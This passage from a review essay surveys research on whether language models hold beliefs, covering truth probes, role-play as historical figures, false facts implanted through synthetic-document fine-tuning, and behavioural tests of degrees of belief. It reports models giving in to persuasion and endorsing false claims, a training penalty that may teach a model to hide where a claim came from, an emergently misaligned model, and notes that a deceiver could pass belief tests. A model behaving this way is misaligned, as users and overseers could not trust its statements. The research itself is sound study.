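Most of these experiments test one or two of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They probed both the main activations and individual attention heads, the parallel units each layer uses to move information between tokens.

Large models did well on accuracy. Steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed later behaviour, which is evidence of use, and probes trained on diverse data found directions that were consistent across subjects, which is evidence of uniformity. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) similarly found that probes trained on the outputs of attention heads consistently did better than probes trained on whole layers.

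Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have attitudes to propositions on some standard philosophical accounts. They mention minimal functionalism, a version of the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays. Moderate coherence fits this conclusion if models are held to the ordinary human standard. It fits less well if models fail on simple negations or paraphrases, which people seldom get wrong. Average coherence doesn't show whether a model's failures are of this kind.

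Training a probe on diverse data is a sensible way to look for a general direction, but success on the training subjects doesn't show that the probe has found one. In the earlier example, where true sentences about cities lie at (1, 0) and true sums at (0, 1), a probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both subjects correctly by adding the model's two separate directions together. It would fail on a third subject with true sentences at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1), because it would score them all zero. Evidence for uniformity therefore has to come mainly from subjects left out of training.

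### Several representations or one that takes time

There are two ways to interpret the unevenness. A model may have separate states that help it handle geography, counting and perhaps fiction or logic, which a probe trained on many datasets combines, instead of a single representation of truth. Alternatively, it may have a common representation of truth but need several layers to compute it, so probes fail when applied to layers that are too early.

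The results on negation support the idea that the model computes truth gradually. The direction that ignores "not" dominates in earlier layers, and the general direction dominates later. Once it does, the probes for simple facts point in similar directions from layer to layer. Herrmann and Levinstein mention a related finding by Marks and Tegmark, that probes work better in later layers as sentences become logically more complex. We would expect this if the model evaluates A, then B, and only then "A and B". The success of probes trained on easy sums is also consistent with gradual computation, since sums and facts share a direction once the model has worked both out.

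Counting is harder to explain in this way. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of five cities could tell true statements from false ones fairly well, while the probe trained on lists of two almost failed on the same activations. The activations therefore contained some information about the right answer, but not along the direction that worked for simpler statements. Either the model represents the truth of such statements differently, or the activations contained only partial results, such as a rough count not yet compared with the number in the sentence.

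Letting the model write out the count before it reads each statement could help decide between these explanations, because the model could then easily check the statement against the text. If a probe trained on simple facts then worked on these statements, its earlier failure probably came from unfinished computation. If the probe still failed even though the model labelled the statements correctly, separate representations would be more likely.

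The answer may also differ between kinds of truth. According to Poulis and colleagues, Ying and colleagues proposed in 2026 that models encode truth along a spectrum from general to specific, with limited transfer between empirical, logical and fictional truths. A model could then have one direction that represents truth across most subjects and others that do so for only some.

### Whether belief requires uniformity

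Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, meaning that it makes a representation useful to researchers. If a model tracked truth in a piecemeal way, they would accept that it had beliefs in some sense, but not that it had a single belief-like representation. They also think whether a representation counts as uniform depends on the available techniques. If researchers had a theory that predicted which layer to probe for each kind of sentence, truth stored in different layers could still count as highly uniform.

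This makes uniformity an odd condition on belief itself. A model doesn't acquire beliefs because someone invents a better probe. If researchers needed one method to read a woman's beliefs about geography from brain scans and another for her beliefs about arithmetic, we wouldn't conclude that she had no beliefs about one of them.

Working uniformly across subjects is still evidence that a state represents truth. A direction that separates true and false sentences about cities might be tracking continents. If it also works on Spanish translations and easy sums, continents can't be the explanation, and truth becomes a better explanation. A state that separates true and false sentences on only one subject might also represent truth, but researchers have fewer ways to rule out the alternatives.

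A related condition does seem to be part of belief, namely that a believer can combine beliefs about different subjects. Someone who believes that the museum closes at five and that the walk takes forty minutes concludes that she must leave by twenty past four to arrive before it closes. For a model to do something similar, its later layers must be able to use verdicts from different subjects together, even if it stores them along different directions and no single probe can read both.

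Researchers could test this with mixed sentences such as "Paris is in France and 37 + 15 = 52". They would change only the state that marks the sum as true, then see whether the model rejects the whole sentence while still accepting the part about Paris. A model with separate directions for geography and arithmetic could pass this test. If it failed despite judging each part correctly on its own, it would have two sets of belief-like states that don't work together, and a better probe wouldn't change that.

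## Belief, pretence and whose belief it is

A student can prove that there is no largest prime number by first supposing that there is one. She represents the claim as true and writes down the conclusions she draws from it, but she never believes it. A state in a language model might likewise represent a claim as true and shape the model's output, even though the model is only supposing the claim, pretending to believe it or attributing it to someone else.

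### How supposing differs from believing

Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, as Hofweber and colleagues argue, but not for supposition. The student's supposition serves its purpose by leading to a contradiction, which it couldn't do if it were true.

The student also violates no norm of coherence when she supposes that there is a largest prime while believing that there isn't. Hofweber and colleagues add that a norm may not apply to a system at all. For example, the norm against contradictory beliefs applies to a person but not to a toaster, which is neither rational nor irrational. So if a model marks "The Earth orbits the Sun" as true in one conversation and as false when it speaks as Aristotle, this is a fault only if both states are beliefs of the same believer.

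Nobody can identify a standard of correctness by inspecting an activation, but belief and supposition should also differ in how a system uses them. The student's supposition that there is a largest prime affects only her proof. If a friend asks her at lunch whether there is one, she says no. Contrary evidence gives a believer a reason to change her mind, but the student can go on supposing something her friend has just shown to be false.

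### What characters in a story believe

Readers keep track of what characters believe without sharing those beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for something similar in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one of two versions. The researchers followed each version with a statement about the pitcher.

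| Version | Statement | True in the story | Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| Noor doesn't see it | It contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| Noor doesn't see it | It contains oat milk | No | Yes |

They trained linear probes on the outputs of single attention heads at the last token. Many heads carried readable information about whether the statement was true in the story. Most probes for the character's belief did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 percent accurate.

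A linear probe couldn't do this by adding up one signal for whether the statement is true and another for whether Noor saw the swap. If each signal is 1 or −1, she believes the statement exactly when the two match, and no weighted sum of the signals separates matches from mismatches. So those heads must already carry information that combines the signals.

Zhu and colleagues also edited the activations. When they asked the unedited model what the character believed, it was right 95 percent of the time if she had seen the change in the story, but only 33 percent of the time if she hadn't. Pushing the activations toward "true for the character, false in the story" raised accuracy to 66 percent when she hadn't seen the change, but lowered it to 85 percent when she had. Pushing in a random direction left the 33 percent unchanged, so the improvement didn't come merely from disturbing the activations.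 The targeted edit helped less when the model had to predict what the character would do, raising accuracy from 30 to 41 percent.

The researchers describe the states that follow the facts of the story as the model's own beliefs, but Noor and her pitcher are fictional. A human reader believes that, in the story, the pitcher contains almond milk and Noor thinks otherwise. If Mistral has a belief here, it is also about the story. Such a state can be correct without the model accepting anything the text says, as a posterior over a text's source can.

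### Speaking as people of another era

A model can also speak as a character instead of reading about one. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B speak as ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and as five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They used four methods:

- A system prompt, which is a set of instructions ahead of the conversation, described the character's identity, era, way of speaking and limits of knowledge.
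- Up to 32 questions and answers gave biographical details in the first person without naming the character.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers that another model had written in character.
- Open Character Training started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer answers that fit this description over its own out-of-character answers, and then fine-tuned it on self-descriptions written in character.

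With the system prompt, Llama answered questions about its name, birthplace and era in character every time, and after fine-tuning it did so 98 percent of the time. With the biographical details, it did so about half the time overall, but 80 to 100 percent of the time for some famous people and never for some obscure ones.

To test whether the model also took on the characters' beliefs, the researchers compared two kinds of false claim. The first kind was widely believed in the character's time. For Darwin, an example is that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. The second kind was on similar topics but already known to be false. An example might be that barnacles are plants, which Darwin, who studied barnacles for years, would have rejected. Both kinds are false today, so a state that tracks the character's opinions should differ between them, but one that tracks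 truth should not.

The researchers trained truth probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements and rescaled the scores:

rescaled score = (score − average for false) / (average for true − average for false)

The researchers rescaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. If the raw averages were −3 and 5, a raw score of 1 would become 0.5. Fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, so they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

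For comparison, they included a model with emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, had made it behave badly more generally. They also tested behaviour by making each model assert a false claim, challenging it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recording whether it stood by the claim. In a separate test, they checked whether the model reasoned from the claim when it answered a related question. The table shows results for Llama.

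| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Answers that reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The system prompt and the biographical details also left the truth representation almost unchanged. A model can therefore speak fluently as Darwin while its activations still represent most of his mistakes as they did before.

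The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. Its rise of 0.28 is only for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, which moved more than any other kind. The figures for the characters are averages over all the claims that people in their eras got wrong.

Role-play had a small selective effect. Under all four methods, scores fell less for claims that people in the character's era believed than for matching claims they rejected. But after ordinary fine-tuning, the false claims that people believed then scored only 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims accepted both then and now.

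The fine-tuned model's behaviour fits this account. It defended 65 percent of the era's true claims, 14 percent of its false ones and 0.5 percent of claims that the era also rejected. It often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character, so a breakdown of the role doesn't fully explain the retractions.

Open Character Training is harder to interpret because a model that was only playing a character would also defend the character's opinions, and the researchers kept the prompt describing the character in place during the tests. The rise in the probe score suggests that the training did more than improve the acting, but a clearer test would be to tell the model to drop the role and then give it a task where the mistake would matter.

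### Whether the probe tracks plausibility

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probe may track how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text, instead of belief. The mistakes of past eras are mostly plausible-sounding falsehoods, whereas they trained the probe on simple factual statements. The scores give this concern some support. If fine-tuning raised the score for the era's mistakes by 0.05, to 0.43, they scored about 0.38 before it, well above a typical false statement. Differences in wording could also explain that high initial score.

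The small effect of the prompts is evidence against one version of the concern, that the probe tracks how likely a statement is in the current conversation. If it did, the Darwin prompt should have raised the score of the aether claim a lot, because a text by Darwin is much more likely to endorse the aether than a modern text is. But the probe might still track how plausible a statement is in texts generally, and telling a model to play Darwin needn't change that.

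The researchers also found that the direction separating what an era believed from what it rejected was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so the probe isn't simply detecting what the character would say. The fine-tuned model was also more likely to defend claims with higher scores. It defended about 7 percent of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27 percent of those one standard deviation above. The link also held when the researchers used how much training had changed each claim's score, which suggests that it isn't only due to the model being more willing to defend plausible claims.

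### The network, the conversation or the character

If Llama did come to believe in the aether while playing Darwin, the believer could be the network, the conversation, or the character. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the language model itself has beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues instead that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation.

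Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, recounts why Chalmers identifies the user's conversation partner as a *thread*, a series of runs in which each run receives the conversation so far from the one before it. A model's weights can't be the partner because they are only numbers until a machine runs them. The machine can't be the partner either, because one machine serves many conversations and a conversation can move between machines. A provider can even switch to a different model partway through without seeming to replace the partner. The runs in a thread are linked by something like memory, which many philosophers think is also what makes someone the same person over time.

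Congdon objects that two different models could in principle take turns writing single tokens, and the conversation would probably still make sense. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist only at the level of individual tokens. Chalmers could reply that memory holds a thread together, so changing the model needn't break it. But the example creates a difficulty about belief, because a thread's beliefs about anything it hasn't discussed have to come from a network. Suppose one of the alternating models has learned that a certain river flows north, and the other that it flows south. If nobody has mentioned the river, the text doesn't determine which of these the thread believes, and there may be no fact about it.

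The case for treating the character as the believer depends on what it means for a model to play a character. Shanahan and colleagues argue that people should understand a chatbot's behaviour as role play, without attributing human mental states to the model. In the simplest version of this view, the chatbot plays a single character. In a subtler version, it keeps many possible characters open, and the conversation narrows them down. According to Dung and Thormann (2026), such views usually hold that the output resembles a character's behaviour closely enough to make talk of the character's beliefs and feelings useful, but that the model itself lacks genuine mental states.

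This isn't pretence in the ordinary sense, which requires the pretender to have beliefs of their own. An actor who plays a flat-earther, for example, has a different belief about the Earth from the character's. If Sturgeon and colleagues' probe does detect what the model takes to be true, their results look more like ordinary pretence than this view allows, because the model's statements about the aether differ from what it represents as true.

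In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) asks whether it could ever make sense to call such agents conscious, given that what they do can be seen as "merely" role play. Putting "merely" in quotation marks leaves open the possibility that role play is more than an empty show.

### Playing a character and realising one

Chalmers thinks that a model doesn't role-play its usual character, the helpful assistant. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes him as saying that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". To realise a character is to have the states that make someone that character, rather than to act as if one had them.

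Jack Lindsey replied with a transcript in which someone asks John F. Kennedy when he was born and Kennedy answers, "1917." A model can write Kennedy's line as easily as the assistant's, but it would be odd to say the model realises Kennedy. One could say it realises its own idea of Kennedy, but Lindsey thinks this starts to sound like role play.

If the character's statements conflict with the model's internal states, as they do over the aether, that is a sign that the model is playing a part. A match between them is weaker evidence that it isn't. The model's internal states match the assistant's statement that Paris is in France, but an actor playing a geography teacher also agrees with most of what the teacher says.

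On Hofweber and colleagues' account, rewarding truthful answers can give a model beliefs. Such training mostly rewards what the assistant says. Nobody trains a model to match the facts as we now know them when it plays Kennedy or Darwin. If this account is right, the assistant has a better claim to beliefs than characters that a prompt introduces. The account could also help answer an objection to realism about personas. *Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) argues that realism can't explain how training would produce personas' mental states, and instead treats personas as fictional characters that the model generates.

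Chalmers also offers a way to set the dispute aside, using the concept of *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief that P if it can be interpreted, from its behaviour, as believing that P. This is how interpretationists define belief, but Chalmers doesn't claim that quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He considers them easy to have, because even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of an apartment.

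Congdon thinks quasi-beliefs are too easy to have for the concept to be of much help, since even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would have them. If a single prompt can turn a model into a villain with the opposite quasi-beliefs, he thinks it is better to speak of predictions that depend heavily on context. Chalmers holds that a consistent core of behaviour is enough for interpretation to work, even if other behaviour is unstable. An interpreter also doesn't have to take every statement at face value. When the fine-tuned Darwin withdraws most of his era's mistakes after a mild challenge, the best interpretation of the whole conversation may be that the model never quasi-believed them.

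### Facts implanted by prompts and training

An activation is at most a momentary judgment, so a model's standing beliefs would have to lie in its weights. Researchers can study how lasting a model's beliefs are by implanting a false fact and testing how deeply the model holds it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F and that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. They compared three methods: a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit to the weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as true.

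They first tested whether the model used the implanted fact in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run. The prompted models and those trained on documents mostly used the implanted facts, but direct edits worked poorly.

The researchers then challenged the models. In one test, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact. Models trained on documents usually kept it, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity, for instance, used it to solve physics problems but could recognise it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

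For most facts, standard truth probes classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false after either prompting or training on documents. A truth probe can therefore give the same result for a claim that a model soon abandons and one that it defends, so it is a poor test of whether the model believes a claim or is only going along with it.

The effect of prompting here does not necessarily conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that role-play prompts barely change the truth representation, because the prompts and measures differed. Slocum and colleagues' prompts argued for one particular fact, while the Darwin prompt described a person and left the model to infer his opinions about the aether. Slocum and colleagues counted reversed verdicts on pairs of answers, while Sturgeon and colleagues measured how far the scores moved.

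In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that marked implanted falsehoods as false and also worked on other subjects. They found one for most implanted falsehoods, but it missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. They caution that detecting an implanted fact doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. For example, the generated documents contained unusually many words of surprise, and the probe may have picked up a trace of this.

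In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make facts in a prompt work more like implanted ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts. Before each document, a marked part of the prompt stated the fact it was about. They then put new false facts in the same place. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of such responses rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

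The condition about citing the prompt helps distinguish holding a belief from attributing it. When the original model went along with a false fact, its answer almost always cited the prompt, much as a reader might report what Noor thinks. Further training that penalised such remarks made them less common. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the penalty makes the results harder to trust, because a model might learn to leave out the attribution without changing how it treats the fact. The facts also held up less well under challenge than those implanted by training on documents about a single fact.

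They also used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations in the model's middle layers into words the model is inclined to produce. When the original model dealt with a false fact from the prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the trained model, these words appeared no more for false facts than for true ones. This is evidence that the trained model wasn't internally rejecting what it wrote, but it doesn't rule out supposition, because the student working on her proof can also suppose that there is a largest prime without constantly thinking that there isn't one.

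### Core beliefs under pressure

A model might hold more firmly to what it learned from a vast number of texts than to newly implanted facts. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested claims that much else depends on. They tried to persuade models that 2 + 2 = 5, the Earth is flat, evolution is false, the Moon landings were fake and Barcelona is the capital of Spain, though they regard the last as less central than the others.

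Each model first rejected the false claim. The researchers then pressed it over 20 turns without offering specific evidence for the claim. Some messages appealed to friendship or trust. Others argued that the model's convictions were only statistical products of its training, or used its earlier concessions against it. The researchers counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment.

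All eight models from October 2025 gave in, typically after three to eight turns. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner, for example, accepted Barcelona as the capital after the user argued that friends should trust each other. Eight successors from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted longer and were harder to sway with appeals to friendship. But the researchers still got them to give in, mostly by arguing that the models couldn't really know anything.

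Sokol and colleagues conclude that the claims didn't work as core beliefs under these conditions. They expect someone with a core belief to keep it even when she can't answer an argument against it. A person who can't refute the sceptic's suggestion that she is dreaming still believes she is awake.

The researchers' criterion for giving in was easy to meet. They ran the 20-turn conversation about each claim five times and counted a model as giving in if it did so in any of the 100 turns. The charts don't distinguish a model that declared the Earth flat from one that suspended judgment. The researchers also didn't test people with the same script or compare these claims with minor facts, which models might have abandoned sooner.

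The models may also have been pretending to accept the claims. Sokol and colleagues told them not to accept the claims merely as hypotheses and excluded answers that did so openly, but they acknowledge that a model could go along with a user without saying so. They suggest probing a model's activations when it gives in. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that this might not rule out pretence, because prompts made their probes classify false claims as true even when the models later abandoned those claims.

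What the models lost also depends on whether the believer is the network or the conversation thread. Each run began in a fresh conversation, and the model again rejected the false claim at the start. A person who is argued out of a belief usually still lacks it the next day, but talking a model out of the claim that the Earth is round doesn't change its weights, so the next user gets the same network. If the network is the believer, it may still have the standing belief that the Earth is round, but if the thread is, it may have lost that belief for the rest of the conversation.

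## Beliefs inferred from behaviour alone

Slocum and colleagues had to challenge their models to find out which implanted claims the models would defend, because truth probes didn't distinguish these claims from the ones the models soon dropped. Interpretationists go further and say that having a belief consists in behaving in this kind of way, so a believer need not contain any particular state that a researcher could find.

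### Making sense of conduct

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder start from a definition by Goldstein and Lederman. Under this definition, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

The definition has to mention rationality because a single action fits too many explanations. Suppose a man walks into a cold lake in his coat. He may believe a child is drowning and want to save her, or he may believe the lake is a ballroom and want to dance. Donald Davidson's solution was to credit people with beliefs that are mostly true and consistent. David Lewis imagined working out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him, assuming that Karl believes and wants roughly what someone with his history ought to.

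Wilder applies the same reasoning to language models in an essay on what he calls "LLM psychology". Any behaviour can look rational if we attribute strange enough beliefs and preferences, so attributing beliefs is useful only relative to some standard of what a rational agent would believe. Predictable behaviour isn't enough to justify attributing beliefs either, since we can predict a clock perfectly without attributing any to it.

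In decision theory, Savage's theorem shows that if an agent's preferences are coherent enough, it acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. Those probabilities can count as its beliefs.

### What a degree of belief implies for action

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that is only roughly rational and whose preferences are unknown. It derives two conditions that the agent's actions must meet if the probabilities it reports are its real beliefs.

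First, the agent's reports must include everything it knows about the outcome that affects its choices. Suppose a model reports that each of 200 patients has a 30 percent chance of having a disease, then recommends treatment for 100 of them. If 45 of those 100 have the disease, compared with 15 of the others, the reports are right on average, since 60 of 200 is 30 percent. But the patients recommended for treatment have the disease three times as often as the others, so the model must have used information that it didn't report.

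Second, as the reported probability rises, the agent's choices must shift toward actions that are worth more if the patient is ill.

The argument requires that the agent's preferences depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill, not on anything else in the patient's file. Without this restriction, a theorist could explain any behaviour by saying that the agent wants, for each file, to do what it did.

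Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks, asking for a probability and a decision in separate conversations. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions carried information about the disease that the reported probabilities lacked, though usually not much. Adding the decision to a statistical prediction of the disease reduced the prediction's squared error by an average of about 5 to 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15 percent for Llama. The second condition held strictly in nine combinations and clearly failed in one. The other six were compatible with a weaker version of it.

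A model that met both conditions would act just like some roughly rational agent with those beliefs. Yamin and colleagues say that meeting the conditions is closer to failing to refute the reports than to proving them true, because a sophisticated deceiver could also meet them.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Yamin and colleagues tested whether the probability a model reports could be its belief. Smolin and Wilder instead treat the report as one noisy sign of a hidden degree of belief, z, which they infer from many answers.

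The researchers used three domains. In the first, a model decides whether a patient needs a test for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judges one player. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and forecasts which of two conditions will produce the higher average result. Each domain had 500 cases, and the researchers gave nine models 16 prompts about each case. In three of the prompts they asked how likely the event was, and in the other 13 they asked for a yes-or-no decision.

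Twelve of the decisions came in groups of three that should have the same answer. The table shows one group for a kidney patient.

| Framing | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 percent |
| Costs | Missing a patient with the disease is twice as bad as screening one without it |
| Bet | Accepting gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise |

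If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above one third. The other groups used thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 percent.

For a decision with threshold τ, the rule that connects belief to action is

logit P(act) = α + β [logit z − logit τ]

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, α is the model's general leaning toward acting, and β is how sharply the model responds as z passes the threshold τ. Suppose z = 0.75, τ = 1/3, α = 0 and β = 2. The odds for z are 3 to 1, which is six times the threshold's odds of 1 to 2. Because β is 2, the odds of acting are 6² = 36 to 1, a probability of 0.973. If z were 0.2, the probability of acting would also be 0.2.

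In the main analysis, each decision has its own α and β, and the rule leaves out τ, so the fitted numbers show where the model actually switches from "no" to "yes". The analysis also assumes that the numerical probability the model reports equals z on average, which ties z to the probability scale.

The researchers estimated these numbers from one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, which is how often the prediction correctly ranks two cases on which the model answered differently. Guessing scores 0.5. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower. These models' chance of acting rose with z, but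 weakly and with a lot of noise.

Harder tests applied the rule to decisions in a new framing, such as bets when it had been fitted only to thresholds and costs, in a new domain, or both. The predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation for the most capable models, but they were considerably worse than before for weaker ones. An observer who has learned how a capable model bets on kidney disease can therefore predict a good deal about how it votes in Werewolf.

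For the best models, predictions from the single reported probability improved on guessing by over 90 percent as much as predictions from all the other answers combined. Weaker models' reports were less predictive. These models also often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act under the equivalent threshold. Such a model might give an event a 60 percent probability but refuse a bet that gains 2 points if it happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the model may still have a single degree of belief, which it translates badly into numbers and bets.

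### Why the rule has to be simple

A single number, z, can encode any behaviour if there are no restrictions on how to read it. For example, 13 yes-or-no decisions can become the 13 binary digits of z, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Reading the digits in order would reproduce all 13 decisions, even if the model had made each one at random.

Smolin and Wilder's rule excludes this because a higher z can only make acting more likely, whatever the decision. Suppose β were so large that the model always acted when z was above a decision's switching point and never when it was below. With 13 decisions, and so 13 switching points, z could produce at most 14 of the 2¹³ = 8,192 possible patterns of answers. Real choices are noisier, but the rule still makes most patterns very unlikely, so the data could easily have contradicted it. The researchers also tried adding a second hidden number and using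 a more flexible curve, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

The restriction doesn't fully settle what z is about. In all the kidney decisions, whether to screen a patient or accept the bet, "yes" makes more sense the more likely the disease is. A model that was simply more inclined to say "yes" about some patients could therefore produce much of the same pattern. The strongest model shown responded to the stated thresholds almost as instructed in all three framings, which counts against this explanation for that model. A bet that pays out if the patient is *healthy* would be a more direct test, for the same reason that varying the user's goal helps in the umbrella test. A model that believes the patient is ill should decline this bet, whereas one generally inclined to say "yes" should accept it.

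The inferred belief can also vary within a single case. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each one. Typically, about half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning also generally predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning. This bears on whether the belief belongs to the network or to the conversation.

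### Stated reasons and inferred reasons

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found that a model's stated reasons are a less reliable guide to its decisions than its reported probabilities.

They gave eight versions of fairly small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, choices between two options that each had four features rated low, medium or high. In one theme, the options were drugs and the features were efficacy, safety, durability and adherence, which is how well patients stick to the treatment. The model had to choose a drug and name the feature that mattered most. From the choices alone, the researchers estimated a weight for each feature:

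logit P(A) = β₀ + Σ (weight of feature × A's lead on that feature)

Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety, 0.6 for durability and 0.4 for adherence, and β₀ is zero. Drug A is two levels better on efficacy, one level better on durability, and one level worse on both safety and adherence. The weighted sum is 3 + 0.6 − 1 − 0.4 = 2.2, so the model should choose A about 90 percent of the time. The inferred reason is efficacy, because it contributes most to the choice. If the model's stated reason is durability, it doesn't match the inferred one.

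On new problems, the estimated weights predicted the models' choices 80.4 percent of the time, but the inferred reason matched the stated one only 61.0 percent of the time. Near-ties between features explain part of the gap. The reasons disagreed in 42 percent of cases when the top two features contributed almost equally, compared with 11 percent when one feature was clearly ahead. The models did not name features arbitrarily. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant feature, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named that feature at most 0.3 percent of the time.

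Freedman and Toni also looked at 314 cases where the inferred reason differed from the stated one. Removing the information about the inferred reason changed the model's choice in 59 percent of them, compared with 36 percent for the stated reason. The inferred reason was evidently the better guide to what affected the choice.

These results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's because a reported probability is about a patient, whereas a stated reason is about the model's own decision process. People can be right about the weather and wrong about why they chose a coat. But the weights in this experiment describe priorities more than beliefs, so the predictable choices are weak evidence that the models believe anything in particular. Freedman and Toni claim only a local form of "superficial belief", a term that draws on Eric Schwitzgebel's view that belief depends on stable patterns in outward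 behaviour.

### Confidence that breaks the laws of probability

Rational degrees of belief should also be consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to the event not happening. Someone could sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the event happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The model would spend $1.20 and get back $1 either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books to test models' probabilities for future events, arguing that numbers that are inconsistent in this way are hard to interpret as probabilities at all.

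Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested coherence with two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where this author was born?" They compared the model's confidence on the full question with its confidence once it knew the country and only had to name the capital. Naming the capital leaves less to work out, so they expected the model to be at least as confident there. They measured confidence by sampling 16 answers and taking the share that agreed. Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking was more confident on the two-step question in 31.0 percent of cases.

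When the researchers asked the model for a number instead, violations fell to 4.9 percent. The model reported near certainty about almost everything, which left little room for its numbers to differ, so the drop isn't a sign of greater coherence. Good calibration, meaning claims given a probability of 0.8 are true about 80 percent of the time, doesn't guarantee coherence either. A model that is right 40 percent of the time and always reports 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, even if it reports 0.4 for each of five rival answers.

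The figure of 31 percent probably overstates how incoherent the model's beliefs are. Matta and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on treating the share of sampled answers as the model's degree of belief. Sixteen samples also give only a rough estimate of how often the model agrees. If its true rate of agreement were 0.8 on both questions, it would still agree more often on the two-step question about 41 percent of the time by chance.

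A coherent model could also fail the test. Suppose the author was born in Bhutan but the model wrongly believes she was born in Norway. The model is then nearly certain that the answer to the two-step question is Oslo. When it learns that the country is Bhutan, it may be less sure of the capital. Its confidence falls because the second question is about a different country, which is consistent with the laws of probability.

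Yamin and colleagues found other signs of incoherence. In their medical tasks, a model's overall probability of disease should equal the average of its probabilities for different kinds of patient, weighted by how likely each kind is. If a model assigns high blood sugar a probability of 0.6, and the disease a probability of 0.4 with high blood sugar and 0.1 without it, its overall probability of disease should be 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28. The models usually deviated from this rule much more than a statistical predictor trained on the real data. Models whose decisions matched their reports well didn't necessarily follow the rule closely.

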